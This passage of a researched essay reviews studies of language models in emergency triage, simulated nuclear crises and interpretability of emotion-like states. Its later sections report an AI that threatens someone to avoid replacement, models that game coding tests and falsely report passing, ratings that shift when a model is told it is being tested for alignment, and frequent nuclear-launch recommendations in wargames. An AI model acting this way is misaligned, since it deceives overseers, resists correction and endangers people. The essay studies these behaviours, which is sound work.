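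The team also made the simulated patients overly anxious, which lowered MIRA's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. In a sample of 80, that difference could easily be chance. But a frightened patient is much easier to deal with in a chat window than in a treatment room, and no physicians took this part of the test for comparison.

The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models have surpassed, so an agent built today would probably score higher. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) introduces a faster system that gives a probability for every option at each step. It diagnosed 546 emergency admissions with 86.5% accuracy in a median of 2.2 seconds. Language-model agents were 86.1% to 91.7% accurate on the same cases but took more than 90 seconds. The time saved would matter in a cardiac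 arrest, but for most emergency patients, blood tests take far longer than either system.

### Emergency physicians and chest pain

Germany has no separate speciality of emergency medicine, so neither MIRA nor o1 had been compared with specialists in it. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) came closer to such a comparison by recruiting four attending physicians from the emergency department whose chest-pain cases it used. They worked through the cases on a computer, ordering tests and receiving the results. The physicians were right in 36.8% of 307 encounters, while Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, was right in 57.0%.

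The gap was narrower for diagnoses that need immediate treatment. The physicians missed 42 of 125 time-critical cases (33.6%) and the model missed 31 (24.8%), rates the paper treats as comparable. The physicians also spent more on tests, a median of $613 per patient against the model's $105, mainly because they ordered about three times as many scans.

Almost two-thirds of the physicians' chest pain diagnoses were marked wrong, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often emergency physicians misdiagnose chest pain. The physicians in the test wrote their diagnoses in the terse Chinese style of their hospital, while the AI agents used the fuller format of a discharge list, which may have made the agents' answers easier to match with the correct ones. Some physicians also seem to have rushed. The paper counts an episode of under 30 seconds as only a submission, because nobody can read a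 laboratory report that fast, and its comparison covers only 307 of the 377 encounters that the physicians completed. If some of them did not take the exercise seriously, the problem was too little pressure, which the inverted U from stress research predicts will hurt performance, as too much pressure does.

### Sorting patients by urgency

Triage is closer to a crisis decision than diagnosis is, and there are figures on how well hospital staff do it in real conditions. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a 2023 audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 American emergency departments. The audit compared the urgency level staff assigned on arrival, on a five-point scale, with the care each patient turned out to need. Staff rated 28.9% of patients too urgent and 3.3%, or 176,131 people, not urgent enough. They placed only about two-thirds of the patients who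 needed a life-saving intervention in the most urgent group. They also underrated the urgency of Black patients about 19% more often than that of white patients.

Unlike the physicians in the simulations, these staff worked with crowds, noise and time pressure, so their error rates include any harm caused by stress. The audit cannot separate that harm from the effects of the scale or of having only a few minutes with each patient.

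Ashour and El-Banna's meta-analysis (October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage but could pool only four, all about predicting which adults would deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUC was 0.874, so 87.4% of the time the AI would rank a patient who becomes critically ill above one who doesn't. The four studies differed a good deal, and the 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a new setting was 0.80 to 0.92. In studies that also measured the usual triage method, the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

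An AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, but a department also has to choose the score at which a patient goes to the front. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients are critically ill, and that the scores of the ill and the others follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.874 then allows both of these results, among many others:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
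| 90% | 63% | 74 | 980 |
| 80% | 78% | 44 | 1,960 |

Ashour and El-Banna therefore also modelled what might happen if a department changed from ordinary triage to triage with AI. For every 10,000 visits, they projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Depending on how the ends of these ranges pair up, avoiding one miss would cost between about one and ten false alarms:

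45 / 38 ≈ 1.2

120 / 12 = 10

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the invented example about unfamiliar cases, the change would be worthwhile anywhere in this range. But the figures come from assumptions about thresholds and how common critical illness is, not from observed patients. Few of the underlying models had been tested on patients from other hospitals, where the sepsis alarm did badly.

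Language models may cope better with such changes. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found them more robust than conventional machine learning to distribution shift and missing data in emergency triage.

### A chatbot that underrated asthma

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, suggests how soon a user should see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports its responses to 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 52% of its responses to clear emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately.

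That figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In one explanation, the chatbot correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then concluded that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. It made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The pattern suggests that it recognises textbook emergencies but has trouble when the danger is that an illness will get worse.

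Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test with six other models and varied how the models had to answer. On the same four emergency cases (each illness with and without test results), the share of answers that were too low changed a great deal:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underrated |
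|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as an error told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also depended on something the patient had to check first, but the test did not let the patient reply. The same team found the opposite effect in a separate experiment with a different asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

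The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they have not shown that its errors came only from the answer format. A model is also unreliable if its advice on a severe asthma attack changes with the answer format, even if its average performance looks acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay these patients, but they had physicians set the correct answers and did not test other physicians. The American audit gives some reason to think that experienced staff sometimes delay such patients.

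### Details that should not matter

ChatGPT Health's responses sometimes changed when the patient's medical need had not. In cases where two levels of urgency were defensible, a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the description also included normal laboratory results, which do not measure suicide risk.

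Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested this weakness on real outcomes (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). They took emergency records from two American hospitals and paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, but only one of whom later got worse. They then asked several language models which patient to see first. With neutral records, the models picked the patient who later got worse much more often than chance. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and asked again, making 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

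Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the healthier patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Results varied widely between models. A stigmatising phrase did more harm than a neutral phrase for the same idea, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

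A history of frequent visits can carry some medical information, so a changed answer does not always reflect prejudice. The difference in answers between two phrasings is harder to defend. Staff are also known to take patients who visit often less seriously, but the experiment included no nurses or physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have changed their answers more often than the models did.

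Medical records often contain the phrases that mislead a model. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of clinical notes, depending on the type of note. A busy doctor's irritation with a patient can therefore affect a model's decision months later, even if the model has no emotions.

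### What the record leaves out

A patient's written record sometimes contains enough information to identify the problem. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient in the Boston study who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The AI flagged the patient's history of lupus, a disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that it was the cause. An AI has an advantage in finding such clues because it can read old notes without getting tired.

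Other clues, such as a grey face or pain that a patient plays down, reach the page only if someone writes them down. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's researchers, said that a physician looks at patients and can "hear the hesitation in their voices". Rodman said the models are very good at combining information that a physician has already selected, but not at gathering it by examining the patient, calling other people and investigating. General practitioners' unease about sick children contained information that their examination had missed, and in a text-only test physicians have no patient in front of them to prompt such unease.

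Removing these cues handicaps the physicians more than the AI, because physicians are trained to use them and o1 had no way to receive them. Nobody knows how much of o1's lead of nine or 13 patients at triage would have remained if the physicians had seen the patients in person. A fair bedside test would also have to give the AI a camera and a microphone, and Brodeur and colleagues note that in existing studies, current models perform worse with such inputs than with text.

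The "limited information" at triage included a nurse's note, vital signs, a presumptive diagnosis and a rating of the patient's urgency. The nurse had already seen the patient, chosen which questions to ask and judged how serious the case looked, so o1 was giving a second opinion on an assessment the nurse had begun. In a disaster, the nurse might have time for only a few words per patient, and a model working from those words could not detect what was left out.

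## Language models in simulated international crises

In a wargame, players act as leaders or commanders and respond to an invented conflict as it unfolds. Researchers now give such scenarios to language models. An invented crisis, unlike a hospital case, has no known right answer, so researchers can only compare a model's choices with those of people, other models, or the same model on another try.

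### Security experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made the most direct comparison with experts. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis between an American aircraft carrier group and a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The game had two moves:

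1. The team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon.
2. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired, causing casualties among the militia. The team then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game. In each game, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary team members and then stated the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the set-up.

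The game offered 21 possible actions. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched the experts best. For 16 of the actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often it and the experts chose them, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, a real difference could easily go undetected, so these counts may overstate the agreement.

The remaining differences were mixed. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon select targets. In the second move, all three favoured increasing arms production, but there was otherwise no clear pattern. Payne summarises the study as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, a firmer claim than these results support.

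The models' responses were also more aggressive when Lamparth and colleagues asked them to simulate longer discussions. The researchers scored each response by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. By this measure, longer discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level, while GPT-4o tended to go beyond it. Instructions could also have the opposite of their intended effect. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

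The simulated discussions were poor. Imaginary team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to debate. The researchers called this "farcical harmony". When they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the teams' choices did not differ significantly. This is a serious fault in a model meant to imitate people, though it would matter less in one meant only to give good advice.

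### Students and newer models

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with graduate students at American universities. The students worked in groups, each representing a government or organisation, in simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same background reading and menus.

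In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students from 25% (Grok 4.1) to 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from picking at random among three to six options.

Part of the fall comes from the wildfire simulation, which produced the most agreement but had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The second round included only 45 decisions, so each one changes the figure by more than two percentage points. Low agreement does not mean that the models chose badly, because the students were not crisis experts and their choices were not a standard of quality.

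The study also rated the severity of each action on a six-level scale. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, with the students in the middle of the range. But the models' written explanations emphasised stability, coordination and reducing risk, so an official who read only them could easily miss that the recommended actions were becoming harsher.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

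In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

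In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in the disputed area. Models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never withdrew or chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The most accommodating choice a model made was to return to its starting position, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of all choices.

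All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, respectively, and the accident program raised both to all-out war. These two cases are evidence of the danger of escalating to a point where a single accident can cause all-out war, but not evidence that GPT-5.2 would choose it.

Deadlines reversed how the models fared, helping GPT-5.2 and hurting Claude. GPT-5.2 also escalated much further with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out war, the median of its highest level in each game rose from 175 to 900.

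The reversal rests on few games. Leaving out those that GPT-5.2 played against itself, it played four without a deadline and lost them all, then won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference and its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance that all six would fall among the eight with deadlines would be:

28 / 924 ≈ 3%

A reversal in the other direction would have been equally striking, so the chance of seeing either by coincidence is about 6%. The change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated makes coincidence less likely. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as one in which the regime's survival was at stake, so the story changed along with the time limit. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate their effects.

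Winning a game is also a doubtful measure of a good decision. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, although one side slowly lost territory. A real government might consider that a success. Against other models, GPT-5.2 showed the same restraint and lost every game that had no deadline, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely.

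Like people, the models could recognize a danger or an error of their own and still not act on it. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Several models also noticed signs that GPT-5.2 was about to escalate near a deadline, then predicted that it would hold back.

### The same question five times

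Twenty-one games are too few to show how stable a model's choices are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used written scenarios instead of interactive games, which allowed a much larger sample. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict that might turn nuclear. In those 76, the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model advised and whether the text included sentences that added pressure. Eight models each answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

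The models chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers to the escalation scenarios. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use them more often than any other model (1.9% of its answers), but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other (58%), so a single average would describe its behaviour poorly.

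All five answers were identical for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. This sounds like near-random behaviour, but small doubts add up over five tries. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would repeat it five times in a row less than half the time:

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

But if every prompt were like that, at least four of the five answers would agree on about 84% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, so the models must have been much less stable on some prompts than on others. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from such prompts.

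People expect consistency to be one of a machine's main advantages, and it is largely why simple formulas beat clinicians. Language models are not automatically consistent. They choose their words partly at random, and the researchers left that randomness at a common setting and shuffled the order of the options each time. An organisation could reduce the variation by turning the randomness down, but it would then get the same answer every time without learning that others had been nearly as likely. A consistent model is also not necessarily safe, since Gemini was both the most consistent in these crises and the most likely to use nuclear weapons.

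Pressure had a small effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers changed by between −1.3 and +8.3 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for three of the eight models. Such wording is not the same as stress, but it might push a frightened adviser towards extreme options, and it hardly changed most of the models' answers. Changing the country being advised had a larger effect. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but the study cannot establish whether it does.

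The fixed menu left out much of what diplomats do, such as sending private signals or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives they gave combined listed options or attached conditions to them. The study has no human answers to the same scenarios, so it doesn't show whether experts would be more consistent or threaten nuclear force less often.

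### One sentence about being tested

Telling models that they were being tested for alignment had a large effect on how willing they said they were to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as the leader of a country and rate their willingness to launch a full-scale war from 0 to 100. Each of the 32 cases described five features as either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated each case ten times. The models then rated all the cases again with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

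Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, by as little as 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and as much as 27 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average dropped almost to zero.

The added sentence also changed which factor influenced the ratings most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. The models seem mostly to have given less weight to reasons for going to war, rather than more weight to civilian lives. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the influence of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations of a model's scores. The influence of civilian victims rose from 0.81 to 0.88, a difference that could be due to chance.

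This matters for anyone who buys a model based on its safety tests, because a model that detects it is being tested may act more peacefully than it will in use. But the sentence both announces a test and mentions human values, and the mention of values could reasonably serve as a hint about what to consider. The experiment cannot separate these effects, and Chupilkin does not claim that any model was being deceptive. People also behave better when they know someone is judging their values, and the experiment had no human group for comparison.

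The result counts against the language model, because the ratings changed even though the forecasts for the war were the same in both conditions. A leader could receive a rating of 27 one day and zero the next for reasons unrelated to the war.

### Reasoning in Japanese

Changing the language can have a similar effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a game in which two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha in the last round, after nine prewritten rounds of rising tension. A nuclear launch destroys Beta, wins the game at once and carries no risk of retaliation. The prompt contains nothing about civilians or ethics.

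In one version, Alpha is already winning and has no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 English runs and in none of 30 Japanese runs. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha could win only by launching, the rates were similar, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended a launch less often in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but it recommended one every time in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

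A poor translation could have caused such a difference, so Touchent kept the English prompt and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given the same description of the game, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The instruction itself also had a large effect, since telling the model to write its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%.

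Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more associations with the victims of nuclear weapons. Japanese has a prefix for things exposed to the atomic bomb, used for people, pianos and streetcars. Claude's reasoning in Japanese often referred to moral costs and millions of lives, though no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Moral language was also associated with restraint in English. In the version where Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral terms and 11 of the 17 without them. However, Touchent compiled the list of terms after reading the answers, and the model may have used moral terms because it was already heading towards restraint.

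If the explanation is right, a model can pick up some of the restraint that horror at nuclear weapons produces in people. It would learn this restraint from the language people used to write about that horror, without having to feel it. The restraint would also be unreliable, because a change of language could remove it.

### Does a lack of fear cause the escalation?

Researchers have argued about AI escalation since 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five language models lead countries in a simulated world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025.

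One explanation is that machines do not feel dread. Payne points out that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that the taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on such feelings. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of early attempts by the US military to replace the human players in wargames with computer models. The models' play was more "rational" but led to more nuclear use. Researchers attributed this to a lack of moral values and empathy.

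Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a second explanation, arguing that the models' training text contains a great deal of writing about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. Strategists have written at length about how to threaten an opponent, while successful compromises may be less well documented.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose that the design of the game is responsible for the escalation. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, with nothing worse than nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not change this, but when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were soon used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and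 say that their results cannot settle the matter. Their results could also differ from Payne's because their players wrote their moves freely, while his chose from a menu.

Payne's prompts contained similar pressure. Some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated this phrase to explain why it had to act decisively. In Touchent's prompt, Alpha's leadership expected to win. A model that launches in such a game may simply be following its instructions.

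In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, a language model also acted as referee, deciding the result of each action. Glenn Matlin's *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) warns that a model in this role can itself escalate the conflict, because everyone else responds to the events it describes. Matlin argues that such games should be used to expose weaknesses in AI advisers, and that they should not inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe.

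GPT-5.2 took part in several of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the design matters.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five options in a varied set of crises | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | The last round against an opponent who cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of answers |

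The rates are not strictly comparable, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in a single question. Even so, they vary far too much for GPT-5.2 to have one fixed attitude to nuclear weapons.

The game's design cannot be the whole explanation either, because different models behaved differently in the same game. On Touchent's English prompt, with the two sides level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached the level of strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed far below it for 40 turns. Differences in the models' training must also contribute, though no one outside the companies can say which ones.

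The lack of human fear explains little of this variation. If no model feels fear, they all share that trait, so it cannot explain differences between models or between two versions of one game. It might still explain why escalation is common overall, but testing this would require people to play the same games, and neither Payne nor Touchent had human players. Models' choices in a game also cannot show whether they have emotion-like states.

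Human players might also launch readily in a game that rewards it, because they would have nothing to fear. League and Dawson note that wargames push players towards action in a way that real life does not. In the Taiwan Strait game, even expert teams that had de-escalated in the first move chose aggressive actions 65% of the time in the second. Comparing models with people in a wargame therefore cannot show whether real fear would have held the people back, since neither faces real consequences.

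History does not provide the missing evidence. In about 80 years of nuclear weapons, every crisis between great powers has ended without their use, but Payne mentions that this record may reflect survivorship bias. Either fear or luck may have prevented their use, and Petrov's correct judgement in 1983 is only one case.

### What fear does not correct

The argument about dread also depends on human feelings pushing leaders in the right direction. McDermott (2026) lists overconfidence and three other psychological biases that affect decisions about nuclear weapons. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect plans to go faster and more smoothly than they do. The illusion of validity is the unearned confidence that a neat story gives, which Kahneman and Klein also warned about. The prominence effect is the tendency to give one consideration, such as national security, so much weight that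 others hardly count. McDermott argues that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on these biases, and that new weapons, including AI, add to the danger by increasing time pressure and the risk of misperception.

Fear does not fix most of these problems. A leader who is afraid of looking weak may give security even more weight. Sympathy is also limited. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, has spent many years studying an effect called psychic numbing. People feel strongly about one victim in danger, but their feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even weaken. A leader is not a thousand times more distressed by the thought of a million deaths than by the thought of a thousand.

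Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could worsen such human blind spots, speed up a spiral of escalation, and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. On this view, asking whether the person or the machine decides better leaves out much of the risk, because a model can influence a decision that a government has not handed over to it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, but a model could still help write the options that a president reads.

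The instability of the models' answers could strengthen the illusion of validity in particular. A president under pressure would probably see one well-argued recommendation, with no sign that the model might answer differently if asked again. On about a quarter of the benchmark's escalation prompts, asking the same model again could have changed a nuclear threat into a non-nuclear response, or the reverse.

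## Tests of whether language models have emotion-like states

Whether "emotionless" fits a machine depends partly on what it does and what it learned from. A collision-avoidance system calculates with distances and speeds, none of which correspond to fear. A sepsis alarm can learn doctors' habits from patient records, but it only has to output a score, and representing anyone's feelings would hardly help it do that.

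A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Emotions matter for that task because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one. The developer then trains the model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. No developer can specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with patterns from human text, including how frightened people behave. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) proposed this explanation in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* and looked for such patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

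### Finding "afraid" inside a network

As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept such as fear. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Claude wrote short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. There were 171 emotion words, with 1,200 stories for each.
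2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left whatever was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The third step gives, for example:

direction for "afraid" = average activation in "afraid" stories − average over all emotions

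The researchers could then measure how far the activations for any new text pointed in that direction. In one test, a user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied. As it rose to life-threatening levels, "afraid" became more active just before the model's answer and "calm" became less active. When the user instead felt great and asked for help getting more, "terrified" was still more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, so the pattern followed the danger and not the user's cheerful tone. A nurse's unease about a patient can work similarly, although a program with a fixed dose limit would also have caught this overdose.

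To find out whether the directions influence the model's behaviour, the researchers used a technique called steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model is working and leaves the prompt unchanged. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Adding "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that turns an even choice into a clear preference:

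1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 77%

Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

### Desperation, misconduct and cheating

The team also steered an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests of misconduct. The model played an AI assistant that was about to be replaced and could try to prevent this by threatening someone. Without steering, it made the threat in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. The version that Anthropic released rarely behaves like this.

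Negative emotions did not all have the same effect. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that weakening the model's representation of "nervous" made misconduct more frequent, as if the model had lost its hesitation. This fits the view that some fear is useful. Removing every unpleasant state from a model might therefore also remove a restraint on misconduct.

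Another set of tests used programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, with code that satisfied the checks without doing the job. "Desperate" became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheating code passed the checks. Strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less often. Sometimes the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a supervisor who read only the text would have seen no sign of the pressure.

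In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in three models from other developers. The researchers built a direction called "task badness" from 1,774 stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning an old piano, that were going well or badly. None involved cheating. They then gave the models programming tasks whose tests contradicted one another and told them not to change the tests.

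On one task, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the "desperation" direction at a moderate strength reduced this to 64%, and subtracting "task badness" reduced it to 39%. A random direction of the same strength made no difference. On a second task, where the model normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding "task badness" raised the rate to 87% and adding "desperation" raised it to 83%.

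Stronger calming was not always better. The table shows results on the first task as the researchers subtracted increasing amounts of "task badness", measured as a share of the typical size of the model's activations.

| Strength subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies that recognised the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

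At the highest strength, the model stopped cheating because it no longer detected that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. An adviser this calm would be dangerous in an emergency. Ordinary ability tests would barely have revealed the problem, since scores on school mathematics fell by only 5.8 percentage points.

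Results were weaker or less consistent in the other two models. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, steering could increase or decrease cheating on the impossible programming task, but it had no effect on a business task with unclear instructions about what counted as cheating. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting "task badness" reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating.

None of these tasks was a crisis decision, but like some emergencies, they involved a demand that nobody could meet. A model asked to find beds for 40 patients in a hospital with room for 30 might produce a plan that only looks complete, though these experiments did not test that.

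### Emotions that improved results

If emotion-like states can make a model behave worse, some might also make it perform better. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small model, Qwen3-8B. They described emotions by three dimensions that psychologists use: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). They found internal features linked to each dimension and steered them on a scale from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. They tested the model on questions in logic, programming and mathematics, on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, and as an agent that planned, made decisions and carried out tasks in several steps.

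Performance was mostly best at moderate settings and worse at low and high ones. The table lists the best setting for each purpose and its improvement over neutral.

| Dimension | Reasoning | Safety | Success as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Mildly pleasant, 3.4% | −3, 52.7% | −3, 16.0% |
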